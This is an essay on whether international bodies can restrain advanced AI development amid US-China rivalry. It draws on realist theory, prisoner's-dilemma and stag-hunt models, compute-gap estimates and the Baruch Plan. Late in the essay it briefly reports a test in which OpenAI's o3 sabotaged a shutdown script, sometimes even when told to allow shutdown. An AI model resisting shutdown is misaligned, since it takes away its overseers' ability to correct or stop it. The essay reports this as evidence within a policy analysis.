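# Can International Committees Constrain How Advanced AI Is Used When States Compete for Security?

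## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

International control of artificial intelligence means rules that several governments accept on who may build the most capable AI systems, who may hold them and how anyone may use them. Many proposals are modelled on the control of nuclear energy. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee work towards "superintelligence", meaning AI far more able than any person. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Later proposals vary, but most picture a committee of states, or of experts appointed by them, working out what is safe for everyone and the members then complying.

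Sceptics doubt the last step. They argue that a government will follow such a committee while little is at stake, but stop once obeying it seems to endanger the country. This dispute began long before AI, in the study of arms control, in which potential enemies agree to limit making, holding or using weapons. The case against AI committees is largely the case against arms control, applied to a technology that is faster and less visible than missiles.

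### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument has four premises, and a reader can test each of them separately.

1. Governments put the survival of the state above their other aims.
2. Advanced AI may decide which states are secure.
3. A committee has no force of its own, so its rules hold only while its members want them to.
4. Other states cannot easily see a violation of a limit on AI, or cannot answer it in time.

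Sceptics conclude that a committee's rules on AI fail to constrain states when the rules matter most. In this argument, a rule constrains a state only if it makes the state act differently than it would have without the rule, so a rule that only requires what governments already intended to do is not a constraint.

The premise about survival comes from international relations theory. *AI Governance*, a 2022 survey chapter by Dafoe, describes great powers as living in anarchy, in which no higher authority can make and enforce laws, so force is every state's last recourse and one state's defences alarm others (the security dilemma). But a government that puts survival first might still follow rules, because it might judge mutual restraint safer. The premise therefore doesn't show that governments will break rules, so sceptics add competitive security pressure, a government's fear that restraint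 will leave it weaker than a rival that does not restrain itself.

American officials talk as if AI will determine which states are secure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) cites a White House document that makes "global AI dominance" the national strategy, and a remark by the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the prize as an advantage that no rival could match. Much of this is belief about systems that nobody has built yet, but such beliefs are enough to put pressure on states to compete. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance in the American war with Iran, but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway.

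Kyle Chan gave evidence on the other side in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026. He argued that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. If he is right, the two governments are partly pursuing different goals. But he adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence, so his testimony only weakens the premise about stakes.

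Committees lack armies, and this is not in dispute. Chatham House finds that most international institutions have no means of forcing the leading AI powers to do anything, and the UN generally cannot override a sovereign government on technology. The idea that rules hold "only while members want them to" can be disputed, because it treats the members' wants as fixed. Those wants depend partly on what other members do. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps, without an outside enforcer, because it gains more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it. If a committee can give each party solid evidence that the others are complying, it may make restraint worthwhile where it was not before, without using force.

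This possibility depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The sceptics particularly fear breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to win an advantage before others can respond. The risk of breakout looks greater with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Dafoe points out that outsiders can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment more easily than a dangerous cyberweapon, and that computer hardware, AI's most tangible ingredient, has civilian uses everywhere. He also sees a difference in the reward for cheating. Once a nuclear power could strike back after any attack, more warheads brought it little benefit, and the 300th hardly mattered. Advances in AI may keep bringing benefits, in which case the temptation to cheat would not level off.

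The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold of the same state at the same time and restraint looks more dangerous than racing. Ferguson's argument is a useful check because he accepts much of the sceptics' picture. He thinks that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction and that Beijing's fear of an American lead is rational. But he draws the opposite recommendation from this, arguing that China should want limits now because it is behind and exposed, and that the United States cannot comfortably afford an open-ended arms race. His argument is about the two countries' interests, and he sees little sign of such an agreement. Chatham House raises another possibility, that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly politically worse than coordinating.

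### The distance between the United States and China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A system can drop out of this group within months as newer ones overtake it. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the second half of 2026, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the lag at three to six months, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that it could be as long as nine months.

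Business Today (2026), however, reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Stanford and Epoch disagree partly because they use different units. Stanford's percentage compares performance at one date, whereas Epoch counts how many months Chinese developers take to match a level American ones have reached. When scores rise slowly, a lead of a few per cent can represent half a year's work. The units do not explain the whole disagreement, because Stanford reports that the two countries have swapped the lead, while Epoch finds that China has never held it. The count in months is more useful for questions of security because it approximates how long the leader could stop improving before the follower caught up.

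The two countries are much further apart in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The same article estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

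A lead of about seven months is large enough to alarm the trailing government and small enough for the leader to imagine losing it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian attributes this to a fear of losing the race, which makes people seize on whatever evidence suggests that China is winning. If Qian is right, a larger measured lead will not by itself reduce the competitive pressure.

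### Rules that often fail and rules that cannot succeed

The sceptical claim has a weak form, that committee rules often fail when a member believes its survival is at stake, and a strong form, that they cannot succeed in that situation. People shift from one to the other in debate, but the difference matters for policy. A government that accepts the weak form might still want an agreement, along with some protection in case it collapses, while one that accepts the strong form has no reason to negotiate except to appear cooperative.

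A single case would refute the strong form of the claim if it showed a government that feared for its security, had a fair chance of gaining by breaking a rule, and kept the rule because of the rule itself or the body behind it. Compliance alone would not be enough, since governments also comply with rules that don't require them to change what they do. Records of what ministers and generals told each other at the time would be stronger evidence.

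The weak form is a claim about frequency, so no single case can refute it. Refuting it would take a record showing that states under severe threat mostly kept limits that put them at a disadvantage. Such a record is hard to compile because governments tend to sign agreements to do what they already intend to do, which raises the compliance rate, and stay out of agreements that would constrain them, which leaves many failures uncounted.

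Sceptics can also protect the strong form from any test. If an agreement lasted, they can reply that the state's survival was never at stake, or that compliance happened to serve its interests. The first reply is fair only if they specified beforehand what counts as a threat to survival. If compliance served the state's interests because inspectors made cheating risky, sceptics who give the second reply concede that the inspectors changed what the state did, which is constraint as the argument defines it.

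### What members let a committee do

"Committee" covers bodies with very different powers. Some only advise, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Others set standards, like the International Civil Aviation Organization, or carry out inspections, like the IAEA. The UN Security Council votes on decisions that can bind even the states that opposed them, although any of the five permanent members can veto. In the most ambitious design, the committee owns the technology. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, for example, would have given an Atomic Development Authority control of dangerous nuclear materials and plants.

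These powers address different parts of the sceptical argument. Advice can change what governments believe about the stakes, and standards settle what counts as a violation. Inspection directly challenges the premise that nobody will see cheating in time. A vote can organise a collective response if the states able to respond want to. Ownership takes the technology out of national control, at least formally, but every laboratory and data centre is on some state's territory, and a government with troops nearby could seize it. The lack of force is therefore a problem for even the strongest of these designs. But we can infer very little about inspectors from an advisory panel's failure to restrain anyone.

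We also cannot infer much about a committee's power to constrain from its benevolence. Dafoe's checklist for institutions includes whether a body legitimately represents the people it affects, whether it is competent and, separately, whether it has influence, such as the ability to change material incentives. A committee could be wise, honest and representative and still lack influence. Agreement on the goal does not make up for that lack. Dafoe notes that governments have not managed to cut the world's nuclear arsenal to the low hundreds of warheads, despite wide consensus that nuclear war would be terrible. An institution could also have power without benevolence. Dafoe warns that an attempt to put an authority above the great powers could end in excessive centralisation or, at worst, global tyranny.

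Good intentions may even worsen the conflict. A committee that acts for all of humanity will sometimes ask one member to run a risk for the benefit of the rest, but that member's government answers to its own population. Impartiality does help in a narrower way, because rivals who would dismiss each other's accusations may believe the findings of a body that neither controls.

### Developing, possessing and using

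A limit on AI can apply to its development, possession or use. For an armed drone that can pick and attack targets without human approval, a limit on development would forbid engineers to build or test the targeting software. A limit on possession would allow the research but bar armed forces from stocking the drones. A limit on use would let armed forces keep the drones but require a person to approve each strike. For frontier AI, a cap on training compute limits development, a rule on who may hold the finished model limits possession, and a ban on letting the model order an attack limits use.

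The choice affects how much a state gives up and how quickly it could break the agreement. An army that accepts only a limit on use keeps the whole capability and could abandon the rule in an afternoon, perhaps by changing a setting. A state that has never developed the software would need far longer to field it, but it gives up more by agreeing, and the evidence of cheating would be code inside laboratories. A limit on possession falls between these two and is hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may look identical from outside.

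The United States and other major military powers had resisted a treaty to ban or severely limit autonomous weapons, so in 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged one unrealistic and saw more promise in principles for their use. Yet limits on use come under strain in the situations that sceptics describe. The US Defense Department long gave priority to keeping a human "in the loop". Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig reported in 2018, in a passage that Dafoe quotes, that even the policy's supporters in the department conceded that such control "cannot be achieved" when a response must be instant. This is evidence of the pressure on such limits, but it does not show how an international rule would fare, because the policy was national and had no committee behind it.

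The best-known restraint on any modern weapon is also a limit on use. Several states possess nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945. Dafoe attributes this partly to a taboo, though a sceptic would attribute it to the fear of retaliation.

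## Whether fear for survival rules out mutual restraint

If fear of retaliation explains why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, then concern for survival has produced restraint. Whether it can also restrain the use of AI depends on whether governments fear a rival's cheating more than the race itself.

### Self-help and the security dilemma

The sceptics' premise about survival belongs to realism, the school of international relations theory that reasons from anarchy. Its best-known modern version is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that each state must look after itself because it can't rely on anyone to rescue it. Even when two states would both gain from cooperating, each must consider who would gain more, because the other could later turn a larger share into military strength. John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great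 Power Politics* (2001). He argued that great powers can never be sure of each other's present or future intentions, so their safest course is to become as much stronger than the others as they can. A state that followed this advice would accept a limit on AI only if the limit held its rivals back more.

Charles Glaser accepted Waltz's starting point but disputed the pessimism about cooperation. In "Realists as Optimists" (1994–95), he argued that states can sometimes protect themselves best by cooperating. A state may lose an arms race, or win it and find that a frightened neighbour has become more dangerous. If these risks outweigh the risk that a partner will cheat, a purely self-interested state should prefer arms control.

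In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) had already explained much about when this would be true. He thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not must react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could tolerate disturbances on the Continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. The dilemma was acute only for Austria, which lived under the same anarchy but was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long.

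On this account, cooperation is easiest when being cheated does little harm and a breakdown of the agreement would harm both sides badly. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack and if states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The last condition is hard to meet with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to exploit them. It does not help much if one state is safe only because it is stronger than everyone else, since its strength lets it exploit others, who then arm.

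Governments act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match their real position. Jervis recalls that Americans who opposed rushing the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while those who favoured it thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. He also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after considering what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

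American policy on AI shows some of the same pressure. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary review of new AI models, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Ferguson reports that Trump signed a weaker version in June. However, the press attributed the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, so we can't tell how much of it was due to fear of China and how much to ordinary dislike of regulation.

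### The game with numbers

Suppose two states each choose between racing and restraint, which here means limiting AI development. The table gives the first state's payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds that follow.

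The result changes if the two states face the same choice every year. Each can keep the limit as long as the other does, and race forever after the first violation. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, including its doubts about whether the contest will continue. Permanent restraint brings 3 every year, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint does at least as well as cheating when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A government that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's therefore loses nothing by keeping the agreement, provided that it expects its rival to do the same and that each would notice cheating within the year.

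This depends on having a later round in which to punish the cheat. Suppose instead that one successful violation ends the contest, and the winner collects 5 every year while the loser gets 0. Cheating is now worth 5/(1 − *w*) against 3/(1 − *w*) for restraint, so cheating is better however much a government values the future. A more patient government is more tempted to cheat, because it cares more about a prize that lasts.

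The sceptics' argument can hold even if a lead in AI might not be decisive. Suppose a violation has a chance *q* of ending the contest and otherwise starts an ordinary race. Restraint then requires a government to give the future a weight of at least 0.5/(1 − *q*), which is about 0.63 when *q* is 0.2 and 0.83 when *q* is 0.4. Once *q* reaches 0.5, no government that discounts the future at all is patient enough.

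But racing may also be dangerous for the state that races. If cheating carries a chance *p* of a disaster worth 0 to the cheat, such as losing control of the system it rushed to finish, then cheating on a restrained rival is worth 5(1 − *p*). Once *p* exceeds 0.4, this falls below 3, and a state no longer wants to cheat on a partner that keeps the agreement. The threshold is the same if success would be decisive, because the risk reduces the permanent prize in the same proportion. Fear of disaster can therefore sustain restraint even when the threat of later punishment cannot.

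It does not guarantee restraint, because a government that holds back alone still gets 0. The game is now what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each stays only if he trusts the rest. If *p* is 0.5 and a mutual race is still worth 1, restraint is the better choice only for a government that is at least two-thirds sure its rival will restrain itself too. A committee's evidence of compliance could supply that confidence, but not indefinitely. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that sincerely wants restraint today may not want it later.

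### Agreeing on the terms

Even when restraint would benefit them, governments still have to choose among many possible agreements. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep it. If they expect to deal with each other far into the future, the agreement is easier to sustain because a cheat has more to lose. But it is also harder to reach, because the terms will last, so a slightly better share is worth more and each side has more reason to hold out for it. Fearon suggests that this account explains the early Cold War arms competition better than theories concerned only with cheating.

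Rivals negotiating limits on AI development would have strong reasons to hold out for better terms. Freezing training compute at present levels would preserve the large advantage of the top American laboratories, while equal ceilings would eliminate it. The United States and its rival might both prefer either deal to an unlimited race and still fail to agree on which to adopt.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes similar behaviour over nuclear arms. Officials who look eager for talks risk convincing the other side that it can demand concessions in other disputes. A Russian official who wanted to revive nuclear arms control, for example, would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to save it as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Weisiger also thinks that leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as harmful enough to worry about, and that in the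 Cold War it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to change their minds. This explanation, that governments feel too safe to pursue limits, is nearly the opposite of the sceptical argument that they refuse limits because they feel endangered.

### How a close race affects safety

The chance of disaster in the stag hunt was a fixed number, but governments partly choose how much risk they run. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states competing to introduce a powerful technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance, *k*, is *x* − *s*. The first state wins with probability

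*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as *m* grows a smaller lead is enough to win. The winner introduces the technology safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and both states get 0. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures enmity. When η is 1, a government would as soon have the disaster as see its rival succeed.

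More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since giving up a little safety brings a larger gain in the chance of victory. In the extreme case, where any lead wins and both states know the gap between them, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50% risk of disaster. If the two states are level, safety falls to zero. The danger is greater still if both states run risky tests during the race, because the loser's carelessness can then cause a disaster too. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both choose less safety.

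Knowing a rival's capabilities can also raise or lower the risk. A state that learns it is far behind may compete less, while two states that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. For most settings, the safest case was when states did not know even their own capability.

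The paper's historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviets had four. Better information might have calmed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the US government that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme he had not treated as urgent. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right, and nobody knows what value of *m* would describe AI. The model also leaves out agreements, so it describes how states behave without one. Still, it gives a committee reason to be careful about what it publishes, because figures that discourage a distant follower early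 on could push two close rivals into cutting corners near the end.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the sceptical argument to limits on developing AI. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They begin by arguing that China and the United States want different world orders, that AI is a means of shaping that order, and that an agreement on the technology would not resolve their conflict. They expect states to undermine any rules that really restrict their ability to improve their position.

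They give two reasons why Beijing still favours AI arms control. The first is that China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. The second is that it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. In the German case, the other powers knew of the violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspectors would not have helped.

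Their other main objection is that AI is unsuited to arms control, which was designed for weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no visible change in anyone's inventory. They deny that computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or engineering talent could be inspected or capped. They also fear that cooperation would spread the technology, as the 1950s "Atoms for Peace" programme sometimes did when nuclear knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They argue that the United States should instead deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible itself.

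If they are right that China would cheat whatever the terms, the rest of the argument hardly matters, because in both games the best reply to a rival that races is to race. But their evidence for this is China's conduct under trade agreements and the behaviour of other governments. Cheating on trade shows that Beijing will break rules for profit, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it thought a race might end in disaster or an American victory. China's lag can also support either side, since it is Ferguson's reason for thinking that Beijing should want limits.

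Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has some of the problems they find in arms control. Export controls also require someone to keep track of chips, and they report that the existing controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Denial has the advantage that the United States and its allies control much of the supply and can withhold it without China's permission. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing these claims and the "essentially zero" estimate, working from a conversation with one of them. They offer no calculation to support that estimate, though Claude's role in writing the section doesn't make it wrong.

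They also complain that the US government is not behaving as their theory predicts. Its 2025 AI plan mentions China only twice, and its 2025 security strategy treats China mainly as an economic challenge. A government that put survival first and thought its survival depended on AI would have little need for their warnings.

Ferguson worries more that the trailing state will act before it falls further behind. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. He compares the period that followed with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that China cannot count on American self-restraint, and that its risk of a cyberattack grows the longer it waits. It might therefore move to control the Taiwan Strait and with it TSMC, the Taiwanese company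 that makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to resist.

Ferguson's history is in tension with his call for détente. He says that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up in strategic forces, which suggests that China, too, might refuse while it is behind. He answers that American pre-emption is a more serious danger now than it was under Truman. He also proposes a limit on possession, which is easier to accept than a cap on development. The two leading powers would keep models as capable as Mythos out of everyone else's hands without having to give up their own.

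### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

The sceptical argument is strongest if one successful violation could end the contest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to make this possible between nuclear powers. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike or build an almost perfect defence. The strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The enemy could respond to the defence by adding decoys or smuggling bombs in. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

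He also expects military advantages from AI to arrive gradually, giving rivals time to respond. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. He guesses that AI will favour the defender on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground. These arguments considerably weaken the premise about stakes, but they leave some large gaps. A nuclear deterrent protects a state's core territory better than it protects an ally or a disputed island, and Fearon accepts that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly help a conventional attack in the short run. Taiwan, which worries Ferguson most, has no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's reassurance does not cover it.

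The war with Iran gives some evidence of how much control present-day AI gives a state. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with AI helping to find them. Yet Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and when Ferguson wrote in June, the United States could not reopen it by any means it was willing to use. American superiority in AI sped up the bombing but did not settle the war. This may not hold for a contest between the United States and China, or for much more capable systems.

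Copying could also make a lead temporary. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thinks OpenAI may already have done so by June. If followers catch up that quickly, a state that breaks an agreement gains only a temporary advantage, after which its rival could punish it. This is reassuring only if the leader can't do something irreversible in the meantime. How soon the victim could build an equal model also doesn't determine whether it could respond in time.

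Advanced AI can also endanger the state that owns it. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Some of the evidence comes from the sceptics. Dodge and Hochberg cite a May 2025 test in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave a model a script for shutting it down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. The conditions were contrived, and the results don't show how likely a disaster is. But if such behaviour carries over to more powerful systems, a government that races takes on a risk from its own technology, and the contest looks more like a stag hunt. Dodge and Hochberg find the behaviour alarming but still recommend moving as fast as possible.

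A lead can be destabilizing without being decisive. Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government might attack to stop a rival from acquiring a capability that was never feasible. Kreps concludes from this that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which states don't know what their rivals have. Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports Kreps on openness while the race is not very decisive, but counts against her once small leads begin to matter.

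### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts that evidence could eventually settle, such as how long a lead in AI lasts before others catch up, whether a cyberattack can disable a well-protected nuclear force, and how likely a system built in a hurry is to escape its developer's control. Whether Beijing would keep an agreement is also a factual question, but it depends on what its leaders want, including some who are not yet in office.

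Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. The worked game gave a payoff of 0 both to being cheated and to suffering a disaster, which assumes that a government would find defeat by its rival as bad as a catastrophe of its own making. Someone who thinks a world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be intolerable may accept that assumption, but someone who fears above all for the survival of humanity will not. If the disaster is worth −20 instead of 0, cheating on a restrained rival stops being the better choice once the probability of disaster passes 8%, rather than 40%. Two governments that agreed the risk was 10% could therefore make opposite choices because they valued the outcomes differently.

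How much a government should give up for extra security is also a matter of values, as is how much weight it gives to people who will live with the results after it has left office. Sceptics and supporters of an agreement often treat disagreements about these values as disagreements about China. The distinction matters to negotiators because inspectors can supply evidence about data centres but can do little to reassure a government that its rival is equally afraid of disaster.

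## What a committee can enforce without force of its own

Evidence of cheating is of little use to a government unless someone acts on it, and a committee has to rely on its members to do so. Political scientists argued in the 1990s over whether this leaves institutions powerless, and attempts to control nuclear and chemical weapons have provided several tests.

### Whether institutions change what states do

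After the Cold War, Western leaders hoped to secure peace through NATO, the European Community and similar bodies. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, replied that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He defined an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete. No organisation makes states obey these rules, so obedience is voluntary. He argued that the strongest states shape the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. He accepted that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he credited the balance of power and called NATO an American tool for managing that balance.

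Mearsheimer accepted that rivals sign agreements. He thought the Cold War arms treaties were possible because they roughly matched the distribution of power and dealt with fears of cheating. He was more doubtful about collective security, under which states promise to answer any aggressor together, because each government would have to put its own interests aside, join in automatically, and trust the others to come to its rescue. A committee that relied on its members to punish violations of an AI limit would need much the same from them.

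Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accepted that states are self-interested and that nobody can enforce agreements from above. They also granted that institutions would not matter between two states with completely opposed interests. But they argued that, for a given distribution of power and interests, having an institution makes a difference. An institution can give governments reliable information, so they can stop planning for the worst case. When several agreements would benefit everyone, it can also make one of them the obvious choice, which helps with the bargaining problem that Fearon described.

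Keohane and Martin also pointed to Mearsheimer's forecasts. In 1990 he had expected that without a Soviet threat the European Community would weaken and NATO might fall apart, but five years later both were expanding. They also thought it odd that governments would spend so much on institutions if institutions achieve nothing. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers disliked realism and had deluded themselves. Keohane and Martin found that hard to believe when realists had so much influence on policy. However, a government might pay for an institution because it hopes to restrain others, so the spending does not show that institutions restrain the states that pay for them.

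Their better evidence comes from particular cases. Ronald Mitchell found, after allowing for other explanations, that rules on ships' tanks had greatly reduced deliberate oil discharges at sea. Martin studied the sanctions that European Community members imposed on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. Through the Community, members could link the sanctions to its budget, which made a deal possible. Outside the Community, only Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the United States waited until the fighting had started.

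These cases refute the claim that institutions never change what states do. But no government feared for its country's survival when it changed its oil tankers or stopped trading with Argentina. NATO bears more directly on security, but its members were allies with a common enemy. Keohane and Martin admitted that the effects of institutions are hard to isolate, because an institution rarely changes while everything else stays the same.

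### International ownership of the atom

The most ambitious attempt to give a committee authority over rival powers began when only the United States had the bomb. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, then led an American committee that drew up a plan with advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

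The advisers first looked for an inspection system that would provide security, but decided that inspection alone could not. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they reasoned that if nations could run dangerous plants and only good faith and inspectors kept them from making bombs, the ban on bombs would itself encourage secret evasion. They proposed to remove the rivalry between nations by giving all the dangerous work to an international body.

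This Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the advisers were wrong to believe such treatment was possible.

Two features of the design did not depend on the Authority having an army. If a government was running a dangerous plant of its own, that alone would prove a violation, so nobody would have to work out what the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its own plants among many countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The members would get a clear warning and start any new arms race from roughly equal positions.

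President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added a proposal that states agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator, because he thought there would be no time for a long debate. A state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

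The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium. The United States would share its knowledge in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls and penalties were working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left after the survey and given up very little.

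Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council's veto would remain. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before it could reliably check what the Soviet Union was doing.

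The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces how the Soviet position developed through cables from Stalin's papers. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved the idea two days later.

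On 31 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Diplomats kept debating it into 1948, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

### Which obstacle was decisive

Baruch made the veto the central issue, and the US Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project also emphasises the Soviet refusal to give it up. But Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could respond however they liked, including by going to war, with or without the Security Council's approval. If they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not change their minds. This seems right, because the majority that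 Baruch wanted to empower would have had no army of its own.

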